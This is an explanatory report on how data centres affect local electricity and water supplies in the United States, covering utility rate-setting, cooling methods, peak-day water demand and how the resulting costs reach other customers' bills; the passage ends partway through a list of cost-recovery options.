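# Data centres, local water and electricity supplies, and how rising utility bills are attributed to them

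## How electricity and water bills are set, and what a data centre adds

A data centre is a building or campus that houses computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The servers run cloud storage, streaming, business software and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Most data centres buy electricity from the public grid, and many use mains water for cooling, so they share power plants, wires, pipes and treatment works with nearby towns. In the United States, electricity prices began rising faster than inflation in 2025 as data centres multiplied, and many residents and politicians blamed data centres for the increase. Testing that claim requires knowing how bills are set, because the costs a data centre causes can be passed on to households in several ways, or not at all.

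### From a utility's costs to a household's bill

One company usually owns all the power lines in a town. Its customers cannot choose another company to deliver their electricity, so public bodies control the price. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026) sorts American utilities into investor-owned companies, municipal utilities and rural cooperatives. State utility commissions regulate retail rates for the investor-owned companies, and city councils and elected boards mostly do so for the others.

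The commission works from a total called the revenue requirement, which is the amount the utility may collect in a year:

> revenue requirement = (rate base × allowed return) + operating costs + depreciation + taxes

The rate base is the value of the utility's plants, lines and substations in service, minus accumulated depreciation. The allowed return is a percentage that covers interest to lenders and profit to shareholders. Fuel and purchased power are operating costs, and the utility normally passes them on to customers without a profit. Shareholders therefore gain from construction rather than fuel purchases, which is one reason utilities tend to welcome large new customers.

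A hypothetical utility with a rate base of $10 billion and an allowed return of 7% would be allowed a return of $700 million. Adding $1.5 billion of operating costs, $400 million of depreciation and $200 million of taxes gives a revenue requirement of $2.8 billion. If the utility sells 20 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), its average price is 14 cents per kWh, close to the actual US average.

Now suppose the utility builds a $100 million substation that will last 40 years. In the first year, the substation adds $7 million of return and $2.5 million of depreciation to bills, which together come to about a twentieth of a cent per kWh if all customers share it. Over the 40 years, customers pay roughly $244 million, before taxes and upkeep. If the customer who needed the substation leaves early, say by year ten, the unpaid remainder is a stranded cost that somebody else has to cover.

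The commission settles these numbers in a rate case, a proceeding that resembles a trial. The utility files its accounts and asks for an increase, parties such as consumer advocates and industrial customers challenge the figures, and the commission rules. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps from there to the bill. Under cost allocation rules, the commission divides the revenue requirement among customer classes, groups such as residential or industrial customers that share a rate schedule. It then sets charges to recover each class's share. Households typically pay a fixed monthly charge plus a price per kWh. Larger customers also pay a demand charge, based on the most power they draw at one time.

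Prices in any given year partly reflect decisions made well before it, because years can pass between rate cases and a utility usually collects nothing for a new line until the line is in service. Investor-owned utilities requested a record $18.2 billion in rate increases in 2025, compared with $8.2 billion in 2019, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues. Commissions often grant less than utilities request, and any increase they grant can reach bills a year or more later.

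### The four parts of an electricity bill

Whatever a particular bill happens to call them, its charges pay for four things.

| Part | What it pays for | In a vertically integrated state | In a wholesale-market state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Producing each kWh | The utility's own fuel and running costs | The hourly market price |
| Capacity | Having enough power plants for the hours of highest demand | Return and depreciation on the utility's plants | In some regions, separate payments to plant owners for being available |
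| Transmission | High-voltage lines over long distances | Mostly part of the utility's rate base | Charges under federal regulation |
| Distribution | Local poles, wires and transformers | Part of the utility's rate base | Part of the utility's rate base |

The columns differ mainly in who pays for power plants and who loses money when a plant turns out to be a mistake. A vertically integrated utility owns everything from the power station to the meter. It forecasts demand, proposes plants to meet it, and recovers their cost through the formula above if the commission finds the spending prudent. Customers carry much of the risk because they pay for an approved plant even if the expected demand never comes.

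In a wholesale-market state, independent companies build the plants and a regional grid operator runs an auction for their output. The operator accepts the cheapest offers first until supply meets demand, and every accepted plant receives the price of the last offer accepted. If three plants offer at $20, $30 and $50 per megawatt-hour and all three are needed to meet demand, each receives $50. Some regions add a capacity auction, which pays plants to be available in a future year, in addition to what they earn for energy. Investors lose money if they build too much. Customers are exposed to the market price, and a shortage can raise what they pay for old plants as well as new ones. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees these markets and interstate transmission, while the state commission still regulates distribution.

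In northern Illinois, the local utility, ComEd, delivers power that its customers buy through the market of PJM, the grid operator for Washington, DC, and 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. From October 2026 to May 2027, ComEd's price for supply and transmission together is 10.103 cents per kWh, about 53% more than two years earlier, according to *CUB alerts ComEd customers of new power price* (Chilsen, 2026). ComEd makes no profit on the increase. The price is a matter of record, but Chilsen speaks for the Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group that blames data centres for high capacity prices and is campaigning for a state law to make them bring their own power.

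Customers paid a higher rate in October than in September after credits, even though the price before credits fell nearly 3% from the summer's 10.399 cents. A separate credit on the same bills, which Illinois law ties to energy prices, shrank from about 1.6 cents in September to about 0.1 cents in October. This raised the rate after the credit from about 8.8 cents to about 10 cents.

### Water bills

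Most Americans get their water from a publicly owned system, usually a city department or a special district. A city council or an elected board sets its rates, and in most states the utility commission has no authority over them. The system has no shareholders to pay, so the annual total that rates must cover typically consists of operating costs, bond payments, and construction paid for out of current income. For investor-owned water companies, which serve a minority of customers, the state commission sets rates through rate cases, using the same formula as for electric utilities.

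A new building pays the water utility a one-time connection fee towards the pipes and treatment capacity it will use. Customers also pay a fixed monthly charge, which usually rises with meter size, and a volume charge per thousand gallons, sometimes at higher rates for heavier use. Much of a water system's cost is for pipes and treatment plants sized for the day of highest demand. A customer who uses little water over the year but a lot on one hot afternoon can therefore cost more to serve than the volume charge brings in. If the connection fee was also too low, other customers make up the difference.

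### The scale of the new demand

US electricity use grew by an average of only 0.5% a year from 2005 to 2025, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues. Most of the recent increase has come since 2019, with use rising from 3,813 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kWh) that year to 4,051 in 2025. Data centres used 1.9% of the country's electricity in 2018 and 4.4% in 2023. Their share was about 4.5% in 2024, and EPRI, a research institute funded by the power industry, projects 9 to 17% by 2030.

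The top of that range is nearly double the bottom, and other forecasts have similarly wide ranges. One that Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite runs from 6.7 to 12% for 2028. Some forecasters add up the requests that developers have filed with utilities, while others follow individual projects, and they disagree about how heavily the finished data centres will be used. Requests overstate future demand because a developer can ask several utilities for power but build in only one place. The same problem affects forecasts of peak demand. In 2021 American utilities expected it to grow by 24 gigawatts over five years. By 2024 their five-year forecast had risen to 166 gigawatts, with data centres accounting for about 90.

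Official statistics do not show how much data centres add to electricity demand, because they count them in the commercial sector along with shops and offices. In September, the *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) from the EIA, the US Department of Energy's statistical agency, forecast that total electricity sales would rise almost 2% to 4,135 TWh in 2026, with the commercial sector responsible for 63% of the increase. By October, the agency had raised its forecast for growth in commercial use in 2026 to 3.7%, from 3.3% a month earlier, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026).

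The 2% national growth is spread unevenly, which may make it harder to manage. Data centres cluster in places such as Northern Virginia, Ohio and Texas, and EIA expects PJM to supply nearly 45% of the country's growth in generation over 2026 and 2027. Texas has paused new data-centre connections while it audits proposed projects, but EIA still forecasts that the region containing Texas will account for nearly 40% of the growth in sales in 2027.

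Rivera Rivota and colleagues say that the spread of servers with graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, helped data-centre demand more than double between 2017 and 2023, but this is not a measurement of AI's share. Operators rarely publish a split between AI and other work, one campus may do both, and the utility's meter records only the total. There can therefore be evidence for a claim about how data centres affected a bill when the same claim about AI would be a guess. The effect on the grid depends on how much power the servers draw, and when and where they draw it, regardless of what they compute.

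Utilities call a customer a large load when it is big enough to need its own planning and contract terms, typically tens of megawatts or more. A campus that can draw 100 megawatts and averages 80 uses about 59 million kWh in a summer month. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (May 2026) forecast that a home in the Pacific states would use 660 kWh a month in the summer of 2026, so the campus uses as much electricity as about 89,000 such homes. Where air conditioning raises household use to 1,150 kWh, the same campus equals about 51,000 homes. Press comparisons between data centres and cities depend heavily on assumptions such as how much electricity a home uses. Developers are now planning single campuses of a gigawatt, ten times as large as this example.

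The comparison with homes also omits how steadily each customer uses electricity. A customer's load factor is its average demand divided by its peak demand, and for this campus it is 80%. The Pacific home averages 0.9 kilowatts, so if it draws a peak of 4.5 kilowatts on a hot evening, its load factor is 20%. Utilities must size equipment for the peak but collect much of their money per kWh, so a customer with a high load factor buys a lot of electricity for each kilowatt of equipment it requires. Beer and colleagues argue that where the grid has spare capacity, data centres help to pay for it and leave other customers with less to pay. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, funded their work, but the arithmetic is sound, though it doesn't show how often the grid has spare capacity. A load that runs day and night also runs in the hour of highest demand, and if existing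 plants and lines cannot carry it then, someone has to pay for more.

Distribution is probably the least affected of the four parts of the bill, because a large campus usually connects at high voltage through its own substation and hardly uses the wires on residential streets. Its demand can still require more expensive power plants to run, raise the capacity that a region must secure, and require new transmission lines, and households may share those costs.

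### The price rise to be explained

Average US electricity prices rose by 29% between 2019 and 2025, but most of that was general inflation. The figures most often cited come from *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), a data update from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a federal research centre. According to Utility Dive's (2026) summary of the update, prices after inflation were only 3% higher than in 2019, and they rose by 2.6% between 2024 and 2025 alone. Nearly all of the real increase therefore came in the final year. Household prices rose faster than average, by 33% before inflation and roughly 6% after it. Before inflation, prices rose by 26% for commercial customers and 27% for industrial ones.

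Rivera Rivota and colleagues estimate that residential electricity prices rose at more than twice the rate of inflation in 2025, which now looks a little high. The EIA gives average residential prices of 16.5 cents per kWh in 2024 and 17.2 in 2025, a rise of about 4%, while consumer prices rose by a little under 3%. Revised data may explain the difference between the two estimates. Under both, household electricity prices grew faster than prices in general.

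Between 2019 and 2025, real electricity prices fell in 23 states and rose in 27, with an especially large rise in California. The causes vary by region and include wildfire spending and the price of natural gas.

Electricity prices kept rising in 2026, but at an uneven pace. Facilities Dive (2026), citing federal data, reported that the average price in February was 9.0% higher than a year earlier for all customers and 7.4% higher for residential customers. The average for all customers rose 26.3% in Virginia, 21.9% in Ohio and 19.5% in Pennsylvania, all PJM states. According to EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026), the annual increase had slowed by August to 5.1% for all customers, who paid an average of 14.87 cents per kilowatt-hour, and to 3.4% for households, who paid 18.16 cents. Industrial prices rose fastest, by 7.3%.

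Some of the slowdown for households may be an artefact of how EIA calculates prices. It divides utilities' revenue by the kWh they sell, so in a hot month the fixed charges on a bill are spread over more kWh, which lowers the average. In FRED's *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* (2026), the index for electricity was almost flat from June to September and then rose 0.9% in October. EIA expects a residential price of 18.2 cents per kWh for the full year, nearly 6% above 2025, and 18.7 cents in 2027.

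Household electricity bills have risen faster than prices. *Electricity Bills Were Higher Than Ever in July* (Heatmap News, 2026) reports that the average household paid a record $217 in July 2026. A bill is price times use, and the summer was hot. In August, households bought 7.9% more electricity than a year earlier at prices 3.4% higher, so their total spending rose by nearly 12%. About two thirds of that increase came from higher use.

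## Why cooling uses water, and what saving it costs in electricity

Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. A campus that draws 80 megawatts (MW) on average must therefore get rid of about 80 MW of heat, day and night. Its operator can do this by evaporating water, which takes little electricity, or by using fans and refrigeration alone, which usually takes more. The choice affects both the local water supply and the power grid.

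### From the chip to the outside air

Data centres remove heat in two stages (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*). Server-level cooling carries heat from the chips to a heat exchanger, and facility-level cooling releases it outdoors. Server-level cooling uses air or a sealed liquid circuit and consumes no water. Sites that evaporate water do so at the facility level.

Large data centres have traditionally used cooling towers. The Department of Energy's *Cooling Water Efficiency Opportunities for Federal Data Centers* describes how chilled water absorbs heat from the server halls and a chiller (a large refrigeration machine) transfers that heat to a separate water circuit leading to the tower. In the tower, some of the water evaporates and the rest returns cooler. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so the operator has to drain some regularly and top up the system.

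Amazon mostly uses direct evaporative air cooling, which is simpler. Fans pull outside air past the servers and blow it out again, and about 90% of the time this uses no water. When the outside temperature rises above roughly 85 °F (29 °C), the incoming air first goes through a wet pad, where evaporation cools it.

A dry cooler works like a car radiator. Fans blow air over sealed pipes of liquid coolant, so nothing evaporates. But a dry cooler cannot bring the coolant below the outside air temperature, so on hot days the site must either run chillers or use servers that tolerate warm coolant.

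AI chips packed closely together produce too much heat for air to remove, so operators increasingly pump liquid through metal plates attached to the chips. This changes only how heat is removed from the servers. *Water Use Requirements for Data Centers in Texas*, a white paper from the University of Texas research group COMPASS, points out that the heat that must leave the building still roughly equals the electricity that enters it. Liquid cooling can save water indirectly, because the chips can run on warmer coolant, which allows dry coolers to remove enough heat on more days of the year. However, air still removes a fifth or more of the heat in a liquid-cooled rack, and the air-cooled parts need lower temperatures.

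Developers often call such a site "closed loop". The circuit around the chips is closed, but water may still evaporate outside. Meta's data centre under construction in Lebanon, Indiana, will recirculate the same water through its servers and use no additional water for most of the year. According to Han and colleagues, Meta has nevertheless secured up to 8 million gallons a day from the city for evaporative cooling in the hottest weather.

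### Litres per kilowatt-hour

The industry's standard measure of water use is water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres of water a site consumes divided by the kWh its computing equipment uses. The equivalent for electricity is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.10, cooling and other overheads add 10% to the computing equipment's electricity use.

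Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.68 kWh of heat, so a site cooled entirely this way would use about 1.5 litres per kWh. Reported figures are close to that. Han and colleagues cite 1.55 for one company's evaporatively cooled sites and estimate 1.13 for Google's American data centres, a few of which are air-cooled. In *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026) modelled liquid-cooled sites with evaporative towers in 57 cities and got 0.38 to 2.63, depending on the climate and the coolant temperature. Water use is lower when cold air removes some of the heat without evaporation, and higher when chillers add heat of their own.

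Suppose a site's servers draw a steady 100 MW, or 876 million kWh a year. The table compares evaporative towers with dry cooling. It uses Han and colleagues' planning WUE of 1.2 and their assumption that a site consumes 75% of the water it takes. The PUE with towers is assumed to be 1.10 over the year and 1.15 in the hottest hour.

| | Evaporative towers | Dry cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Water consumed in a year | 278 million gallons | Almost none |
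| Water taken from the supply | 370 million gallons (1 million a day) | Almost none |
| Electricity in a year | 964 million kWh | 1,025 to 1,062 million kWh |
| Power in the hottest hour | 115 MW | 128 to 164 MW |

Han and colleagues report that, of two Google sites in Nevada, the one relying mainly on non-evaporative cooling had an annual PUE 6.4 to 10.2% higher than the other. For the hottest hour, *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (2026) estimates that evaporation cuts PUE by roughly 10 to 30% compared with purely dry cooling.

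Switching to dry cooling would therefore increase this site's electricity use by 62 to 98 million kWh a year. At 8 cents per kWh, the extra electricity costs $13 to $21 for every thousand gallons of water the site no longer takes from the supply, which is more than most water utilities charge. An operator considering only its own bills would usually choose evaporative cooling.

### How much electricity evaporation saves

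Evaporation helps most when the air is hot and dry. A dry cooler cannot cool water below the air temperature, but an evaporative system can cool it to near the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest that air can reach when water evaporates into it. On a 38 °C afternoon with 20% humidity, the wet-bulb temperature is about 21 °C, so a cooling tower can supply water at 30 °C without refrigeration, but a site with dry coolers needs refrigeration. At 35 °C and 70% humidity, the wet-bulb temperature is about 30 °C, so evaporation helps much less. Air conditioners across the region also run hardest on hot afternoons, so a dry-cooled site's extra electricity demand comes when the grid is at or near its peak.

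Amazon has been inconsistent about how much energy evaporative cooling saves. In October 2025, it wrote that evaporative cooling can reduce "operational energy use" by 25 to 35% during peak summer periods, noting in a footnote only that results vary by location and climate. It gave the same range in early 2026 for new campuses in humid Louisiana, in a statement quoted by the American Public Power Association. By June, it was saying that chillers need 25 to 35% *more* electricity, which would make the saving from evaporation only 20 to 26%.

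None of these statements comes with measurements, and it isn't clear whether the range applies to the whole site's power or only to cooling. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) applies it only to cooling. If cooling takes 30 MW of a dry site's 130 MW, saving 30% of the cooling power frees 9 MW. Saving 30% of the whole site's power would free 39 MW, which is more than cooling uses.

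An independent estimate agrees with Amazon's range but is only weak support for it, because it deliberately uses worst-case inputs. Alston, Love and Haider (2026), in *Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid*, modelled a site near Detroit with 200 MW of computing and found that an air-cooled chiller would raise its annual electricity use by 32% compared with a water-cooled one. Their results imply PUEs of about 1.8 with water cooling and 2.3 with air cooling, while the five large technology companies in Han and colleagues' data had averages between 1.08 and 1.16. An electricity saving of 25% or more is plausible in the hottest hours compared with a site running chillers, but it is too high as a year-round figure for an efficient site.

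The electricity saved by evaporative cooling may also be shrinking. In Zhang and colleagues' model, dry cooling had a lower annual PUE than evaporative cooling in 75.6% of the combinations of climate and coolant temperature they tried. The margin was small (the median PUEs were 1.075 and 1.083) and depended on assuming that the evaporative system's spray pumps run constantly. With coolant at 49 °C, dry coolers could work without chillers almost all year in every climate zone. Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips can use coolant at up to 45 °C. However, chips use more power when they run hotter, and an annual average is a poor guide to electricity use on the hottest afternoon, when the grid has the least spare capacity.

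Operators can also combine the two approaches. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* describes a 24-month trial by the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, in which a hybrid cooler cut a data centre's WUE from 1.27 to 0.70 without worsening its energy performance. In Zhang and colleagues' model, running the sprays only above 30 °C cut the median WUE from 1.21 to 0.03. This nearly eliminates annual water use, but the remaining use falls on the hottest days, when demand on the water system is also highest.

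### What sites use and what companies disclose

"Water use" can mean either withdrawal or consumption. Withdrawal is all the water a site takes from a source, including through the mains. Consumption is the part it does not return, mostly because it evaporates. Water drained from the cooling towers usually goes to a sewage works, and others can use it after treatment.

*How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026), a brief from the Pacific Institute, a water research organisation, compiles annual water withdrawals for 65 data centres around the world. Average daily withdrawals ranged from 270 gallons to 3.9 million gallons. The median was 121,000 gallons, about as much as 400 American homes use at 300 gallons each, and a few large users raised the mean to 436,000. Among the 36 facilities that reported both withdrawals and consumption, the typical one consumed 74% of what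 it withdrew, with a range of 10 to 94%. About 76% of all the water was of drinking quality.

Cooley and Shimabuku found that 91% of the data centres in their sample withdrew more than 18,000 gallons of water a day, the average for large American offices in a 2012 survey. Their sample leans towards sites run by big technology companies, and they did not know how large each site was or whether a figure covered one building or a whole campus. Industry representatives have said that most data centres use no more water than a large office building. That may still be true of smaller or dry-cooled data centres, but it is a poor guide to how much water a new hyperscale campus will use.

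Company-wide averages vary just as much. Han and colleagues estimated that the 2024 WUE of five large technology companies' American data centres ranged from 0.10 to 1.36, and that of seven companies that rent out data-centre space from 0.06 to 1.28. They used assumptions to fill some gaps in the data. A low WUE can reflect efficient engineering, a cool climate or heavier use of electricity, so it is hard to interpret without the PUE.

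Amazon reports a WUE of 0.12 for 2025, down from 0.15 in 2024, and says it is more than seven times as efficient as the industry average. That multiple depends largely on which average Amazon uses. In October 2025, it compared itself with an industry figure of 0.36, the same as the national average LBNL modelled for 2023. By June 2026 it was using 0.84, which Axios' *Amazon touts water savings amid data center pushback* (2026) traced to an academic study rather than a reported industry benchmark. Compared with the earlier figure, Amazon would be three times as efficient.

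That June, Amazon's cloud division also published its total water withdrawal for the first time, reporting 2.5 billion gallons for 2025, according to Trellis. Google and Microsoft publish figures for individual facilities. Operators rarely disclose how much water a site takes on its busiest day, the figure a water utility most needs.

### Water at the power plant

A data centre also uses water indirectly, through its electricity. Coal and nuclear plants, and many gas plants, boil water to drive turbines and then cool the steam, often by evaporating water. COMPASS estimates that coal plants in Texas consume 0.5 to 1 gallon per kWh (1.9 to 3.8 litres), nuclear plants 0.5 to 0.6 gallons and gas plants 0.2 to 1.1, while wind and solar need almost none. The average American data centre consumes only about 0.36 litres on site per kWh of computing. Studies that Cooley and Shimabuku reviewed put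 indirect consumption at 2.4 to 12 times direct consumption.

A site that evaporates a lot of water can consume more on site than through the power plants that supply it. With a water-cooled chiller, the Michigan site in Alston and colleagues' study consumed 6.45 million cubic metres a year on site and 4.48 million through power plants. With an air-cooled chiller, on-site consumption fell to 0.21 million, but consumption through power plants rose to 5.91 million. The water used to generate the extra electricity offset about 23% of the on-site saving, but total consumption still fell by 44%.

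Power plants often draw their water from a different river basin than the data centre does, because the plants that increase output may be far away. Alston and colleagues also modelled three proposed Michigan campuses with a combined demand of 4,625 MW. Power plants accounted for 43% of the water consumed, and six of the eight river basins with the largest increases in depletion contained no campus. The model divides the state's grid into four zones and effectively rules out congestion between them, so it can't reliably identify which basins would be affected.

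Total volume can mislead when some of the water comes from basins that are short of it. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) weights water use by local scarcity and finds that dry cooling can reduce total water use but worsen water stress if the extra electricity comes from plants in dry regions. Power plants mostly use untreated water, so Han and colleagues exclude this water when they assess the burden on public supplies. This indirect use affects rivers and aquifers but has little effect on a town's water bills.

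### Whether a small national share makes the problem trivial

Amazon points out that Americans put about 3.3 trillion gallons of water a year on lawns and gardens, more than 1,300 times what its data centres withdraw worldwide. The national share is small. Han and colleagues project that if sites continue to use water at 2024 rates, data centres will account for 0.6 to 1.1% of withdrawals from American public water systems in 2030. Their share of consumption would be higher, at 4 to 7%, because other customers consume only about 12% of the water they withdraw and return the rest.

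Neither percentage shows whether a particular town has enough water. Utilities can move electricity across several states, but moving water over long distances is rarely practical. Ren (2026), one of Han's co-authors, told Vermont legislators in the presentation *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers* that there is no "national reservoir". Zhang and colleagues note that Google's data centres used 29% of the water in The Dalles, Oregon, in 2021. Water saved on lawns in Florida would not have added to that city's supply. A large utility with spare capacity might easily supply the median site in Cooley and Shimabuku's sample, but the same site could strain a small system, especially if it takes most of its water in a few hot weeks.

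## Peak-day water demand and the cost of enlarging public water systems

Demand on a water system usually peaks on a hot day, when residents water their lawns and cooling systems run hardest. The utility must be able to meet that peak and still have enough pressure to fight fires, so part of the system is idle for most of the year. Storage tanks can cover a morning or evening peak, but they help much less in a heatwave that lasts for weeks. Han and colleagues note that a California water system unable to meet its highest daily demand must ask for a halt to new connections until it can.

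A customer's peaking factor is its highest daily water use divided by its average daily use. Customers other than data centres typically have a combined factor of 1.5 to 2.5. Data centres that evaporate water can have much higher factors.

In *Data Centers and Water Use in the Potomac River Basin* (2026), the Interstate Commission on the Potomac River Basin used utility records to estimate that data centres around Washington, DC, consumed about 4 million gallons of water a day on average in 2025 and about 15 million on the peak day. Their demand surges when outdoor watering is heaviest and the river is lowest. They account for only 1% of the region's withdrawals but up to 12% of its summer consumption, even though about 40% of them use air cooling alone.

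### How high the peaks are

Han and colleagues pieced together peaking factors from meter data, planning documents and supply agreements, and put the usual range at 3 to 10.

| Location | Peaking factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, cooling towers | 2.2 | Highest month, multiplied by 1.5 to approximate the highest day |
| The Dalles, Oregon, cooling towers | 2.2 or more | Measured use in a zone where the data centre is the main customer |
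| West Des Moines, Iowa, evaporation in hot weather | 6.5 or more | Highest month, multiplied by 1.5 |
| Prince William County, Virginia, several sites | 10 | Utility data for 2024 |
| Lebanon, Indiana, under construction | 6.3 or more | Reserved capacity compared with the company's average use elsewhere |
| Leesburg, Virginia | About 8 | Reserved capacity compared with the company's average use in the region |
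| Wisconsin, planned | Over 30 | Requested peak of 0.7 MGD and expected average of 23,000 gallons a day |

Only the Oregon and Prince William figures come from measured daily peaks. The Lebanon figure is probably the weakest. Meta's supply agreement there lists 8 MGD at peak and 4 MGD on average, a ratio of just 2. Han and colleagues treat that average as a placeholder and replace it with 1.27 MGD, based on water use at Meta's existing sites.

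Cooling towers evaporate water for much of the year, while dry coolers with evaporative assistance may need it only 5 to 15% of the time. Using assisted dry coolers instead of towers reduces annual water use by a much larger share than it reduces the water supply capacity a site needs. In Han and colleagues' planning figures, a site with 100 MW of computing needs about 2.5 MGD of capacity with towers and 1 MGD with assisted dry coolers, a reduction of three fifths. Its annual water use per kWh falls by roughly seven eighths, from 1.2 litres to 0.15. Liquid-cooled chips might reduce the capacity needed further, to 0.5 MGD.

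### The national estimate

*Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, which Han and colleagues at UC Riverside, Caltech and the Rochester Institute of Technology released in March 2026, estimates how much peak-day capacity American data centres will need. The calculation is short:

> annual withdrawal = computing electricity × litres consumed per kWh ÷ share of withdrawn water consumed
>
> capacity needed = annual withdrawal ÷ 365 × peaking factor

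Han and colleagues estimated water use by averaging the WUE estimates described earlier, which come from company sustainability reports. The five technology companies represent about 86% of the computing load in their segment, and the seven data-centre landlords represent 22% of theirs. Average consumption was 0.55 litres per kWh for the technology companies and 0.65 for the landlords. The researchers assumed that smaller data centres use no water.

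The study takes growth rates from LBNL's forecast to 2028 and extends them to 2030. In its projections, computing load grows by 21 to 29% a year at technology companies and 23 to 32% at data-centre landlords. Water use per kWh either stays at its 2024 level or falls by 5% or 10% a year. To value the new capacity, the study reviews 17 water projects, which cost from under $7 million to $86 million per million gallons a day (MGD), and uses a range of $10 million to $40 million per MGD.

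| Water use per kWh | New capacity needed, 2024 to 2030 | Value with low growth | Value with high growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 697 to 1,451 MGD | $7–28 billion | $15–58 billion |
| Falls 5% a year | 431 to 972 MGD | $4–17 billion | $10–39 billion |
| Falls 10% a year | 227 to 604 MGD | $2–9 billion | $6–24 billion |

Danelski, summarising the study for the University of California, puts the cost at $10 billion to $58 billion, but the low end without efficiency gains is $7 billion. Most of the spread comes from the unit cost, which varies by a factor of four, while differences in growth only double the result. Efficiency gains of 10% a year would reduce the new capacity needed by 58 to 67%.

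Han and colleagues compare the total, which is a peak figure, with New York City's average supply of about 1,000 MGD. Data centres' average use would rise by only 155 to 323 MGD in the scenario with unchanged water use.

The peaking factor matters as much as any other input because capacity is proportional to it. Danelski says daily demand can often reach six to ten times the average, but the national totals are based on a factor of 4.5. Han and colleagues got that figure by adding a 25% reserve to an estimate of 3.5 to 3.7 for Northern Virginia's data centres combined. A factor of 8 would raise the top row of the table to between 1,239 and 2,580 MGD.

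Han and colleagues call a factor of 4.5 conservative, but it may be too high for Google, the largest water user in their sample. Google accounts for 72% of the water the five technology companies withdrew, and most of its sites use evaporative cooling. Han and colleagues' own planning factor for evaporative cooling with towers is 2.5. Applying 2.5 to Google's water and 6.5 to the rest gives an average of about 3.6, which would cut the technology companies' part of the total by a fifth.

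Data centres may also reach their peak water demand at different times. The newsletter mohaunfiltered reports that a utility with long experience of data centres told a Water Research Foundation forum that neighbouring sites did so. If the pattern were dependable, the utility could build for less than the sum of the individual peaks, but it had found no reliable way to predict when a given site would peak. The evidence is also limited to a second-hand account of one utility.

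The assumption that water use per kWh will stay constant now looks pessimistic for new sites. Amazon's water use per kWh fell by a fifth between 2024 and 2025, twice as fast as in the most optimistic scenario. *A Framework to Help Public Utilities Evaluate Data Center Impacts*, by the engineering consultancy Freese and Nichols, also says that most data centres under construction have water-efficient cooling. But if these data centres save water by evaporating it only on hot days, the average peaking factor will rise and offset some of the gain.

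Later publications add less support than their number suggests. Cooley and Shimabuku take their peaking factors from Han and colleagues, as does *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*. ICPRB's figures rest on utility data, but Han and colleagues had already used an earlier ICPRB study to set their factor of 4.5, so the two sources are not fully independent. ICPRB's regional peak of 15 MGD is 3.75 times the average. The evidence for a high peak is therefore good, at least in Northern Virginia, but the national total remains a rough estimate.

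The total is also not a forecast of spending, because some of the capacity already exists. The amount is hard to estimate because the latest national survey dates from 2006. Spare capacity then averaged 0.84 MGD in systems serving 10,001 to 50,000 people and 9.41 MGD in those serving over 500,000.

### From a summer peak to other customers' bills

A data centre that takes 100 million gallons a year averages 0.27 MGD. With a peaking factor of 8, it needs about 2.2 MGD on its highest day. That capacity is worth $22 million to $88 million at Han and colleagues' unit costs. A factory that takes the same amount over the year with a peaking factor of 1.5 needs 0.41 MGD on its highest day, worth $4 million to $16 million.

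If the utility finances the data centre's capacity with 30-year bonds at 4% interest, repayments come to between $1.3 million and $5.1 million a year. If it charges $5 per thousand gallons, the data centre pays $500,000 a year, which leaves $800,000 to $4.6 million for others to cover, before any spending on chemicals, pumping or staff. With 20,000 other customers, that is about $40 to $230 each per year. For the factory, annual repayments would be $240,000 to $950,000, so the same price might well cover them.

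Capacity that a data centre reserves but doesn't use can also cost other customers money. Developers often ask for more than they expect to need, in case of extreme heat or later expansion, and the utility cannot promise that capacity to anyone else. Under California's rules, a system can be legally full while actual demand is below 70% of what its equipment could deliver. The town may then have to expand the system to serve the next housing estate or factory, years earlier than it otherwise would have.

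Debt creates a further risk, because bonds must still be repaid if a customer leaves or switches to dry cooling. Indiana's state revolving fund is financing $560 million of works to bring 25 million gallons of water a day to an industrial district in the city of Lebanon, and Meta has reserved 32% of that supply for its data centre. Han and colleagues value the data centre's share of the new water and wastewater capacity at about $270 million, but they stress that Meta will not necessarily pay that amount. Its payment depends on its contract.

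Elsewhere, developers have agreed to pay for the works. Microsoft committed $25 million in Leesburg for about 0.64 MGD, or $39 million per MGD, which is close to the top of Han and colleagues' range. Amazon has pledged up to $400 million for water infrastructure in Louisiana. Such payments can remove most of the construction cost from local bills, though somebody must still maintain and eventually replace the equipment. They also may not solve a shortage at the source because, as Ren told Danelski, money cannot add to the snowpack.

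A data centre can lower other customers' bills where the water system already has spare capacity. NASUCA's *Data Centers and Water Use* (2025), a presentation from the national association of state utility consumer advocates, says communities with surplus capacity may benefit from this kind of growth. If the utility in the example already had 2.2 MGD of unused capacity, most of the $500,000 would help pay for equipment that existing customers are funding anyway. The benefit lasts until the town needs that capacity for something else.

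### Charging for the peak, or shrinking it

The most direct remedy is a connection fee based on the data centre's highest daily water use. In the example, this fee would be $22 million to $88 million, while one based on average use would recover only an eighth of that. A large upfront payment also protects the utility if the data centre closes early. However, the fee depends on an honest forecast of peak use, so the utility needs daily metering and a penalty for exceeding the reserved amount.

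Utilities can instead recover the money over time. Raftelis and Louisville Water Company's *Managing the “Thirst” for Big Tech* (2026), a presentation by a consulting firm and a Kentucky utility, models three ways of recovering a hypothetical $10 million project:

- A take-or-pay contract, which obliges the customer to pay for a minimum volume, recovers the cost in 8 years.
- A stand-by charge, which is a regular fee for reserved capacity, takes 6 years.
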